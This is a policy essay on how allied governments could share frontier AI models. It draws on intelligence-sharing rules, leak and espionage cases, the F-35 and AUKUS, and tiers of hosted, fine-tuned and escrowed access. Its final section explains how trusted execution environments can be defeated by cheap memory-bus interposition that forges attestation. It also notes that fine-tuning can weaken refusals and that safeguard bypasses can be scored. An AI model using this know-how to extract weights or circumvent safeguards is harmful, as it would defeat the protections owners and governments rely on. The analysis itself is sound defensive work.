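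Markings on a document show who else may have it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence, lists the main ones in its *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016). NOFORN bars release to any foreigner. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to those countries only. ORCON, short for originator control, means that whoever supplied a secret decides whether the recipient may pass it on.

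### One report on its way to Canberra

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which hackers discuss breaking into a data centre near Sydney that runs a frontier model. An analyst writes a report and marks each part separately.

| Part of the imaginary report | Marking | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The hackers' target and timing | SECRET//ORCON/REL TO USA, AUS, GBR | Named recipients in the US, Australia and Britain |
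| How the NSA intercepted the messages | TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN | Americans cleared for signals intelligence (SI) |
| Advice on blocking the attack | SECRET//REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR, NZL | All five countries |
| The whole report | TOP SECRET//SI//ORCON/NOFORN | Americans cleared for signals intelligence |
| A version without the interception details | SECRET//ORCON/REL TO USA, AUS, GBR | Named recipients in the US, Australia and Britain |

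A document takes the strictest marking of any of its parts, so one NOFORN paragraph would keep the entire report from Australia. ODNI therefore requires the originators of ORCON material to separate the findings from the sources and methods. They can do this by putting the text that is safe to pass on below a tearline. Canada and New Zealand still can't receive the shorter version because the first part is not releasable to them, but the NSA could send them the advice by itself.

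An American disclosure officer also has to judge whether Australia should get the report. ODNI's *Criteria for Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* require an identifiable benefit to the United States. The officer must be confident that the recipient will protect the material about as well as the United States would, use it only for the stated purpose and not pass it on without permission. ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* allows exceptions when the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak.

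An officer sharing a text with the Australians can disclose it, which means showing it to them without letting them keep it, or release it, which means giving them a copy. Hosted access to an AI model resembles disclosure, and sending the weights resembles release.

In Canberra, the reader needs an Australian clearance and a reason to see the report. A British analyst's clearance does not carry over automatically. AGSVA's *Sponsoring a Non-Australian Citizen's Security Clearance* (2025), from the Australian government's vetting agency, requires the employer to request a citizenship waiver, explain why it needs the analyst and assess the risk. AGSVA then checks the clearance with the British agency that issued it. The waiver covers one job, and the employer must review it every year. Even with a waiver, the analyst could not read anything marked AUSTEO, which is for Australian citizens only.

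If the Australians then learn that the same hackers are targeting Japan, they cannot forward the report to Tokyo without American approval. ODNI expects agencies to answer routine requests within seven working days, or faster in exceptional cases. An agency that refuses must give written reasons and consider alternative wording. If the Australians had found the threat themselves, they could have decided whether to tell Japan.

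Originator control also makes mistakes and abuses harder to find. Privacy International points out that some governments treat their own oversight bodies as outsiders who need the foreign supplier's consent to see shared intelligence. If a coalition applied the rule that way to AI, a parliament might be unable to inspect a model its own government was using.

These markings work because most readers obey them and fear punishment if they don't, but they don't physically stop anyone from copying a file. They also suit documents better than model weights, since an agency can cut the sensitive paragraph out of a report, but a partner needs essentially all the weights to run the model.

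### From need-to-know towards need-to-share

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda and that at least one had an American visa. The FBI began looking for them only in late August 2001. The 9/11 Commission complained that officials faced no punishment for failing to share information and bore none of the long-term consequences of excessive secrecy. It wanted agencies to balance their "need-to-know" culture with a "need-to-share" one.

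The Commission proposed a network in which agencies kept their own databases but others could search them, as Washington Technology's *Commission calls for decentralized intelligence network* (2004) reported. The Commission also wanted the network to control access to individual pieces of data, so that logging in would not give users access to everything. That same year, Congress passed a law that created a director of national intelligence and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, ordered agencies to share terrorism information effectively.

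Governments often widened access before they put finer controls in place. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on SIPRNet, a military network for information up to the secret level, with hundreds of thousands of users. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 cables and several hundred thousand military reports and gave them to WikiLeaks. Manning needed the network for work but had little need for cables from embassies all over the world.

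The State Department then took its database off the network. A presidential order in 2011 required agencies to put a senior official in charge of protecting and sharing classified information and to start programmes for detecting insider threats, Defense Daily reported. Two years later Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator, took a huge collection of NSA files from a site in Hawaii. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its newest anti-leak software there because the site lacked the bandwidth.

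Snowden's files also held allies' secrets. The British government said that a courier stopped at Heathrow was carrying about 58,000 highly classified British intelligence documents from the collection. Indonesia recalled its ambassador from Australia after another file showed that Australia had tried to listen to the Indonesian president's phone calls. Neither Britain nor Australia had any say in how the NSA supervised its contractors in Hawaii.

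Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents on Discord in 2022 and 2023, many of them about the war in Ukraine. He maintained systems for people who used intelligence, but he did not need to read it himself. An Air Force investigation found that colleagues had noticed him looking at intelligence and taking notes, and that some supervisors had deliberately not reported it in full. He is serving a 15-year sentence.

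All three leakers had valid clearances, so the number of people who could open the files mattered more than the number who needed them. At Grimes's lowest estimate, about four leaks per million people a year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 2% with 5,000 readers and 87% with 500,000. Grimes's rates are shaky, but a hundredfold increase in readers would be a serious problem at any plausible rate.

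The leaks don't show that the Commission was wrong about sharing. They were widely reported, but nobody can count the attacks that wider access prevented. Teixeira's case also suggests that better supervision could have stopped a leak without denying the documents to anyone who needed them.

### Spies inside allied governments

Manning, Snowden and Teixeira became known because they published what they took or gave it to others who did. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in 2007 and quietly sold secrets for more than four years. Many came from a network that the Five Eyes share, and he carried them out of the building on a memory stick. A Canadian court sentenced him to 20 years in 2013.

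Herman Simm held a more senior position, as head of the security department of Estonia's defence ministry. He was in charge of protecting NATO secrets in the country and had a role in granting clearances. He had been working for Russian intelligence since 1995, nine years before Estonia joined NATO. Estonian police arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years for treason. Der Spiegel later reported that a secret NATO study had called him the most damaging spy in the alliance's history.

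A country that accepts an ally's security clearances is trusting the people who issue them. Groves trusted Britain's clearance of Fuchs in 1943, but the vetting had been careless. In Estonia, the official responsible for vetting was a spy. A coalition that gave a new member a copy of a model's weights would therefore want someone outside that member's government to be able to see who was using them.

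### The F-35's three tiers

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the United States developed with eight partner countries. The partners joined at three levels, mainly according to how much they paid towards development.

| Level | Partners | Approximate contribution | What it brought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion | A real say in the aircraft's requirements and the most partner staff in the programme office |
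| 2 | Italy, Netherlands | $1 billion; $800 million | Some influence on requirements and a few staff |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark | $110 million to $175 million each | Usually one representative and little influence on the design |

Companies in all eight countries could compete for work on the aircraft, and their governments could expect a share of the fees from sales to other buyers. Joining cost much less than developing a fighter alone, since even Britain paid only about 6% of the early estimate of development costs.

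Countries that paid more gained influence, but not access to the most valuable secrets. In 2006 Britain threatened to leave the programme unless it could operate and maintain its aircraft independently, and it won assurances on that. But in 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code for the aircraft's software. Partners instead work at laboratories on an American air base in Florida to adapt the files that help the aircraft recognise threats. A country can therefore own and fly the aircraft but still depend on the United States for changes to its software.

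This arrangement protected the source code better than it protected the rest of the programme. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the F-35's design and electronics, partly through contractors' networks. The most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection, and Lockheed Martin, the main manufacturer, said it knew of no loss of classified information. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers in China steal military aircraft data, including files on the F-35.

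That year an intruder also got into the network of an Australian engineering company with about 50 employees, a subcontractor several levels below the Australian defence department. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, other military aircraft, guided bombs and Australian warships. One person looked after all the company's computers, and some of its internet-facing services still had default passwords such as "admin". The intruder had been inside for months before a partner organisation warned the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber agency. Australian officials said the data was commercially sensitive but not classified, and did not name the thief.

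China has since flown a stealth fighter that looks a lot like the F-35, but this is weak evidence of copying, because aircraft built to avoid the same radars tend to look alike. The Australian theft is more useful to a coalition planning its security. The three levels set out what governments could have, but the thieves targeted data held by their contractors, and a country's contribution did not indicate how well its smallest supplier protected that data.

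### AUKUS and the arms-export rules

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in 2021, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines but also to develop technologies such as AI together. American arms-export rules hindered this because companies often needed a separate licence to send military technology even to Australia and Britain. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to exchange much of it without a licence. Australian ministers expected this change to cover more than 70% of the American defence exports to Australia that had needed a licence.

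The United States kept a list of technologies that still need a licence. Congress also required the State Department to certify, before the change took effect, that both allies' export controls were comparable to American ones. Australia made it a crime to supply certain military technology to many foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia, with exemptions for citizens of listed friendly countries.

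The three countries thus made sharing among themselves easier by restricting sharing with others. Australian universities worried about the effect on research with foreign colleagues. After two years, it is too early to tell whether the new rules have increased or reduced theft. The rules also do not provide a ready-made way to share frontier models, because commercial AI generally falls under separate export rules.

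### Does hierarchy make sharing safer?

In *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010), the American political scientist James Igoe Walsh offers a theory of when such arrangements work. Governments gain from pooling intelligence but fear that a partner will defect, for example by passing secrets to others or holding back what it knows. Governments that trust each other can share without much supervision. Walsh argues that sharing is still possible without that trust if one state is powerful enough to create a hierarchy. The stronger state pays for or protects the weaker one, and in return gets the right to direct and inspect some of the weaker state's intelligence work.

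The F-35 programme fits this theory well. Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system, and American officials feared that Russia would learn from its radar how to detect the F-35. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme. Turkey's first F-35s were still in the United States, where its pilots were training, and the aircraft never left. Removing Turkey was expensive, however, because Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million on finding other suppliers.

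AUKUS is also partly hierarchical, since Australia and Britain had to satisfy American officials that their laws were adequate. The Five Eyes are closer to Walsh's trusting partners, because each member controls the secrets it supplies, but the members are still not equals. When New Zealand refused to admit nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s, the United States sent it less intelligence, although New Zealand stayed in the alliance.

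Walsh's theory is less helpful when the betrayal comes from a spy rather than a member state. Simm betrayed Estonia's government along with its NATO allies, and Delisle betrayed Canada's along with its Five Eyes partners. Close American supervision did not prevent such spying in West Germany, one of Walsh's examples. The CIA funded and oversaw the organisation that became the country's foreign intelligence service, but Heinz Felfe, who ran its work against Soviet spies, was a Soviet spy for about a decade until his arrest in 1961.

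The cases support the claim that a leading state can deter an ally's government from misusing a secret if it keeps control of something the ally needs, such as software updates. To catch a disloyal official or a careless subcontractor, it also has to see what happens inside the ally's offices and companies, which even close allies may resent. Comparing the number of leaks in strict and loose alliances would not show whether supervision prevents them, because governments tend to insist on supervision where they already expect trouble.

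### What the Five Eyes said about frontier AI in 2026

The Five Eyes governments have published no comparable rules for sharing frontier models. Their joint statements have mostly concerned the use of AI and defence against it. In May 2026 their cyber agencies issued advice on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Digital Policy Alert lists this advice as *Guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

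On 22 June the heads of six cyber agencies from the five countries warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They urged organisations to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access to critical ones and use AI in their own defence. They did not discuss sharing models among the five countries or protecting weights from theft. At the time, the American order of 12 June still kept Anthropic's two newest models offline.

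The five countries' interior and security ministers did address access when they met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. In the communiqué, which the Australian Department of Home Affairs published as *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, they committed to working more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". They gave no deadline and did not say which models or who would receive them. They also "discussed" which characteristics of a model might call for more government scrutiny, but announced no agreed list.

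The ministers' 2024 communiqué, published as the UK government's *Five Country Ministerial 2024* (2024), already had a separate heading for AI's security risks. The White House soon put the commitment to timely access under strain by asking in September to delay British testing, but it had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October.

Two days after that report, Britain and Canada announced a closer partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information on frontier models' capabilities and risks, and will explore coordinated testing and staff exchanges. Neither government needs to hold a developer's weights to do this, but to test the newest American models they still need the developers' cooperation and, in practice, the US government's.

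## Which forms of access can allies have without holding the weights?

Britain can test an American model without keeping a copy of it. Even if a model stays on its owner's machines, an ally can do much more than test it. The options for access range from reading a test report to running a copy of the model in the ally's own country. Greater access lets an ally do more and depend less on the owner, but makes it harder for the owner to prevent theft or withdraw access.

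### A ladder of access

| Form of access | What the ally can do | What it must take on trust | What can leak | Can the owner end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | Learn what others found about the model's abilities and risks | That the tests were thorough and the report is complete | The findings, including any weaknesses they describe | Only by withholding future reports |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Use the model for ordinary work | How the owner trained the model, and that the service will continue | Answers, which someone could use for distillation; the ally's own requests | Yes, within minutes |
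| Hosted access for evaluators, with safeguards off | Measure the most dangerous things the model can do | That the public will get the version the evaluators tested | Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Yes, but evaluators keep what they have learned |
| Fine-tuning on the owner's machines | Adapt the model to its own language or records | That the owner will protect the ally's data | The ally's data; answers from a version with weaker safeguards | Yes |
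| A copy run by the owner's staff on allied soil | Keep its requests and records inside the country | How the owner trained the model, and that the staff will stay | The weights, through local workers, suppliers or spies | Usually, unless the host government seizes the site |
| A copy kept by a licensed host | Run and adapt the model without the owner's daily help | How the owner trained the model, and that new versions will arrive | The weights, through anyone who can reach them | Only if the host cooperates or technical locks hold |

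Outside a few dangerous fields, safeguards limit a model less than an ally might fear. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%. The safeguards most affect cyber defenders and biologists, whose ordinary work can look like misuse.

Hosted access also exposes the ally's secrets to the owner. Anthropic keeps requests to Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It plans to offer a system that checks records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. That would suit a defence ministry better, though the ministry would still send its requests to Anthropic's model.

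Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An ally can own the result without holding the model. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the original weights stay fixed and the training produces a small file of corrections. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights (100 million in all), the corrections come from multiplying two thin tables, 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, which together hold only 320,000 numbers. The ally could keep that file, which would be useless to a thief without the original weights. But the owner's machines have to process the ally's examples. The owner would also need to test each adapted version, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals.

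### One central service or many licensed hosts

Belfield describes two ways for a US-led allied project to let its members use a finished model. The project could run the model for all members on its own machines, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country. The licensed hosts would adapt the model for particular uses and offer access to it in their own countries.

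Belfield thinks central hosting carries less risk of theft and misuse, while local copies could be more efficient and respond faster. For most uses, speed is a weak reason to want a local copy, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in less than a tenth of a second, while a long answer takes many seconds to generate. An ally has a better reason if it has records it cannot send abroad or fears that the United States will cut off its access.

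Belfield compares licensed hosting to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to nuclear power stations. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts the material. Belfield proposes that a similar agency for AI oversee the project, the transfer of weights and the hosts, to prevent copying and fine-tuning that gives the model dangerous abilities.

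The comparison with reactor fuel is useful because a reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two and a host needs new models at least as often, so the supplier can punish cheating by withholding the next delivery. But inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, whereas a host that secretly copies a model still has the original. A stolen model is also ready to run, while low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb from it. Inspectors of an AI host would have to watch every route by which data could leave the building, unless protected chips could stop the host from reading the weights at all. Central hosting is therefore the better default, and an ally that wants its own copy should have to explain what it needs to do that central hosting doesn't allow.

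### How four arrangements work

Project Glasswing began as hosted access for a short list of defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. They could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic chose partners for what they protect rather than for what their governments contribute. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

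TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, lists 14 foreign countries in the June expansion, including India and neutral Switzerland as well as treaty allies such as Canada and Japan. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Washington restricted the newer models later that month, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the preview model, while ENISA, the EU agency that had still been negotiating its terms, ended up without access.

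Anthropic has since moved from invitations towards applications:

- In August it put Mythos 5 inside a product that scans software and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Customers of such a product have fewer ways to misuse the model than people who can ask it anything.
- In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, the technology site tbreak reported, while Anthropic discussed international access with the US government.
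- In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for verified security professionals.
- In November it invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for American public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for US government work.

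Anthropic now says access depends on vetting and purpose rather than nationality. This is better for allies, but an allied ministry that passes the vetting still has no guarantee that the US government will let it keep its access.

The UK AI Security Institute needs more than ordinary hosted access, because safeguards hide some of what a model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this is why the closed models in July's joint British and American tests ran without safeguards. Tests like these need only a network connection. Belfield thinks official testers may eventually need the weights too, and anyone who wants to study a model's internal workings certainly needs them.

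Britain again has early access, but it depends on the developers' consent. It also depends on Washington's consent, as the White House's short-lived request for a delay showed. American agencies have firmer promises. In June Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff to help the testers and computing power for their research. Allies could ask for the same commitments in writing.

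OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in 2025 to help foreign governments build data centres and use its models. In its statement on the programme's security, OpenAI says no person or organisation will get access to its models, systems or intellectual property without its direct approval. It will also assess the risks before each deployment of a new model, and it warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for some locations. Partner countries commit to investing in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States.

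An ally could therefore have OpenAI's models running on its soil without deciding who may access them or which models are deployed there. This arrangement is close to a copy run by the owner's staff. OpenAI's statement does not specify a security level, so a government cannot tell from it which attackers the company expects to stop. The programme's first project was Stargate UAE, which Woodward and Rogoyski still listed in August 2026 as a main part of the Emirates' AI plans. The Emirates had accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

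In 2025 OpenAI also delivered the weights of one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The laboratory put the model on Venado, a supercomputer on an isolated classified network, for its own scientists and those of two other national laboratories. The isolation protects the weights from ordinary hacking, but it also prevents OpenAI from watching for misuse, repairing the model remotely or switching it off, and OpenAI has to deliver each new version separately.

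Los Alamos is the clearest example of a licensed host, but it is an easy case because it has experience guarding nuclear secrets and answers to the same government that controls OpenAI's exports. An allied laboratory could be equally secure but would answer to a different government.

### Need-to-know inside an AI project

All these arrangements depend on the people who run the machines. A coalition can apply the need-to-know principle to them by labelling its secrets, dividing work among teams and requiring two people to approve the riskiest actions.

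A label on each file would state how sensitive it is, which part of the project it belongs to and which members' staff may see it. Software would then refuse to open the file for anyone without the right permissions. This goes further than a marking on a paper report, which relies on the reader to obey it. In a simple version, the teams might have these permissions:

| Team | What it can use | What it does not need |
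|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sources and filtering rules | The weights or the training code |
| Training | Training code and the results of its own experiments | A copy of the weights outside the training system |
| Serving | Software that runs the finished model | The training methods |
| Testing | The model, through an interface | The weights or the training code |
| Security | Records of who opened or moved each file | The contents of the files |

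Some people have to understand how the parts fit together, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos, so a project cannot compartmentalize everything. But it can keep that group small and vet its members most carefully. OpenAI has compartmentalized some of its work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that employees working on one of its models had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared office space.

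Two-person approval protects against a single disloyal employee. An engineer who wants to copy the weights to a new server would file a request stating the server, the reason and the deletion date. A second person, preferably from another team, would have to approve the request before the system released the weights. Anthropic announced in 2025 that access to its weights required two people.

Suppose that 20 administrators can reach the weights and that each has a 0.5% chance of working for a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.5%. If copying the weights requires two administrators, the thief needs at least two working for them, and the chance of that is about 0.45%. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because an intelligence service that has recruited one administrator may use that person to find another, and busy colleagues may approve requests without reading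 them. A coalition could require the two administrators to come from different countries, so that no single government could order both to make a copy.

Strict vetting could also keep allies out. Belfield notes that many American government facilities require staff to be citizens, which would bar an ally's engineers however trustworthy they were. Staff may also have to disclose their finances and get permission to travel, and many work in cramped, windowless rooms where they cannot take their phones. Belfield expects companies to avoid such rules unless their competitors must follow them too, because the rules would drive away staff and slow research. In the United States, employers generally cannot reject job applicants for not being citizens unless the government requires it.

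According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, the top level on RAND's scale. An ally offering to host weights today would therefore be asking for a level of trust that the owners' own security does not yet justify. The task force has a group working on personnel security, and it wants American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so.

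### Three invented members

Imagine an American-led coalition with three allies: Arvania, Belmark and Corvia.

| Member | Contribution | Security | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arvania | $5 billion and cheap electricity | Strong, with regular outside inspections | Hosted access, fine-tuning, and a copy run by the owner's staff for records that cannot leave the country |
| Belmark | $20 billion and a chipmaking part nobody else can supply | Weak; hackers recently got into two defence contractors | Hosted access with safeguards |
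| Corvia | Forty excellent model testers but little money | Strong but small | Hosted access for evaluators, with safeguards off |

Belmark will complain first, because it contributes the most money and gets the least access. In the F-35 programme, countries that paid more got more influence, and Belmark might expect the same. It could threaten to withhold its chipmaking part unless the coalition sends it the weights.

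If the owner has a 5% yearly risk of theft and a copy kept by a Belmark company would have a 15% risk, sharing the copy would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 5% to about 19%. If the owner's staff ran the copy in Belmark and cut its risk to 7%, the total would be about 12%. The coalition would do better to keep the weights with the owner, compensate Belmark with profits, votes or cheap use of the model, and help it improve its security. It should also tell Belmark exactly what it must fix to qualify for a copy, so that the refusal doesn't seem permanent and insulting.

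Corvia's testers may discover a way to make the model write attack code for power stations. Arvania and Belmark would want to know so they could protect their own grids, but each government that receives the details could leak them or use them in an attack. The coalition could share repairs for the power stations immediately and keep the method among the testers until the owner has fixed the model.

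Arvania seems the easiest member to satisfy, but its secrets would be on machines run by foreigners. If Arvania quarrelled with the owner's government, the foreign staff could go home and leave it with a model nobody there knew how to run. If it trained its own citizens to take over, they would need much the same access to the weights as a licensed host. The two arrangements could gradually become the same without anyone deciding that they should.

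The coalition could reduce these strains by granting access by task instead of by country. Belmark's best hospital might safely fine-tune a medical model on the owner's machines even while the country's defence contractors cannot be trusted. The coalition would have to negotiate and check more agreements, but one weak organisation would no longer limit access for everyone else in its country.

### The problem of dependence

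Allies without the weights remain dependent on the owner and its government. They also cannot inspect how the model works or be sure that the owner has not quietly changed it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country locked out of frontier AI for months, while attackers' tools improve, would suffer real harm even if the restrictions eventually failed. Buying access through a cloud platform does not remove this dependence. In June 2026, customers who used Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer.

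#### Guaranteed service

A contract with the developer could require notice and time to find a replacement, but the developer could not honour those terms if its own government ordered otherwise. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to agree on published criteria for restricting access, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies for breaches. They also suggest that when everyone else loses access, developers keep serving allied countries' cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams.

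An agreement would need a test for when a danger justifies a cut-off. The proposed industry framework that Anthropic described after the June order could provide one. It scores a method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Governments could agree to suspend allied access only above a certain score. If Anthropic's account of the bypass was right, this rule would probably have preserved allies' access in June, because weaker public models could do the same things.

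A powerful government could still break its promise. Allies that supply chips or chipmaking machines could threaten to retaliate, but smaller allies would have little leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski also advise users to have at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries that produce frontier AI, which in practice means the United States and China. For a member of an American-led coalition, following that advice could mean sending sensitive requests to China, the rival from which the coalition is trying to protect its models.

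#### Inspection at the owner's site

Allied experts could examine the weights, training records and safety tests in a guarded room at the developer's site and leave without copies. They would learn far more than they could from conversations with the model, although nobody can yet reliably determine a model's intentions from its weights. They would also learn valuable methods, so the developer would want to vet the experts and limit their notes.

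Inspectors would then need to know that the model serving their country was the one they had inspected. The developer could give them a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters a single number in it. The fingerprint does not show which file a distant data centre is using to answer requests, so inspectors also need surprise visits or trustworthy hardware.

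#### Access in escrow

A coalition could also store an encrypted copy of the weights that an ally may open only in agreed circumstances, such as after 30 days without service. Forethought suggests a version of this for an international project, if it proves technically feasible. To stop the United States from taking the model for itself, the project would split the encrypted weights among its founding members, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before the weights could be opened.

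The proposal's rules for opening the weights could conflict. It suggests nine founding members, so any six could open the weights, even if the United States refused. But a release would also require two-thirds of the votes, and the United States would hold 52%, enough to block it. Allies could therefore be technically able to open a model without having the legal right to do so. A coalition would have to decide in advance which rule takes precedence, because the United States is unlikely to accept a veto that its partners can bypass.

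An escrowed copy is useful only if the ally can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the developer of Kimi K3, a very large downloadable model, recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run it. They estimate that a country would need to spend between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars on its own computing facilities to run models for government and essential services. The owner would also have to replace the escrowed copy with each new release, or the ally would eventually open an outdated model.

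Once the ally opened the copy, it would have all the security problems of a licensed host, probably during a crisis. For most countries, a downloadable model kept at home is a cheaper emergency reserve, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to practise switching to it regularly.

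## Can hardware and cryptography stop a host country from copying the weights?

An ally would be a much safer host if it could run a model without being able to read the weights. Chip makers already sell technology designed to allow this. It helps a lot against hackers and dishonest employees, but much less against a host government that is free to open the machines.

### How confidential computing works

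Encryption normally protects a file only in storage or in transit. To use the file, a computer has to decrypt it, and anyone who controls the computer can then copy it. Confidential computing addresses this by running the program inside a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, the technology is supposed to keep data private even when an attacker controls all the system's software.

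Suppose an American developer wants to run its model on servers that belong to an ally.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the ally's data centre, but keeps the key.
2. A server there loads the software that will run the model into the chip's protected area, and the chip computes a cryptographic fingerprint of that software.
3. The chip puts the fingerprint in a report and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. Engineers call this attestation.
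4. The developer's own computers check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software the developer approved.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The chip decrypts the weights there and nowhere else.

The weights stay encrypted on the ally's disks, so they are useless to a thief who finds a forgotten backup or an administrator who can reach the disks but not the protected area. If the server must request the key at every restart, the developer can end the arrangement by refusing to send it.

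The ally gains some privacy too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers can use attestation to check that only approved software will process their data. A defence ministry could then use a model without letting the developer's staff read its questions. The developer would have to build its checks for misuse into the protected software, since it could no longer inspect the requests.

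For their agenda, Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance. Microsoft is working on the technology with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. In October 2026 the chip designer Nvidia introduced a version for frontier developers that run models on other companies' dedicated servers, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report.

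A developer using such a system has to trust many components it did not build. Gekker and colleagues say even the most advanced deployments depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also describes Nvidia's confidential computing design as complex and proprietary, which makes it hard for independent researchers to study.

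### When the host opens the machine

A hacker in another country can usually attack only a server's software, but a host government can also open the server, attach instruments to it and take as long as it likes. It can practise on similar chips bought elsewhere, and if it damages one machine, it can try another.

In 2025 researchers built the equipment for such an attack for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the device, which observes data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers used it to extract a secret attestation key from an Intel system that passed as fully up to date, which let them sign false reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs with no protection.

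In the example above, the developer would receive a convincing report at step 4 and send its key to a machine that the host could read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three chip makers. The attacker must also control the server's operating system. That would stop many burglars, but a host already has this control over its own servers.

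The weakness exists partly because Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect more memory. An earlier design had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes, whereas the newer one covers up to a terabyte, which is far more useful for large programs. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair the encryption in its current processors with an update, so they expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

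The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix, because physical attacks are outside what its protection covers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. In a separate notice, Intel (2025) acknowledged that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and advised users to check how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

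AMD and Intel do more about software attacks than physical ones. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes, released or planned, for a flaw that a malicious administrator could exploit. When researchers reported that a malicious cloud host could infer secrets from Intel's protected machines, Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers could prevent this by following Intel's guidance. AMD has made at least one exception for physical attacks, recommending updates against one in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* as an extra layer of defence.

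The makers' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, because Amazon or Microsoft guards the data center. But when the host is a foreign government, the guards may work for the attacker. A year before TEE.fail, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

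Chuang and colleagues suggest sending secrets only to particular chips that are known to be in secure places. This would stop someone running a tampered server at a private site, but not a host government, whose data centre would be on the approved list. The developer would therefore need its own guards at the data centre, or at least inspectors, cameras and seals, and the arrangement would start to resemble a copy run by the developer's own staff. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical inspection can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

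### Secure weight modules

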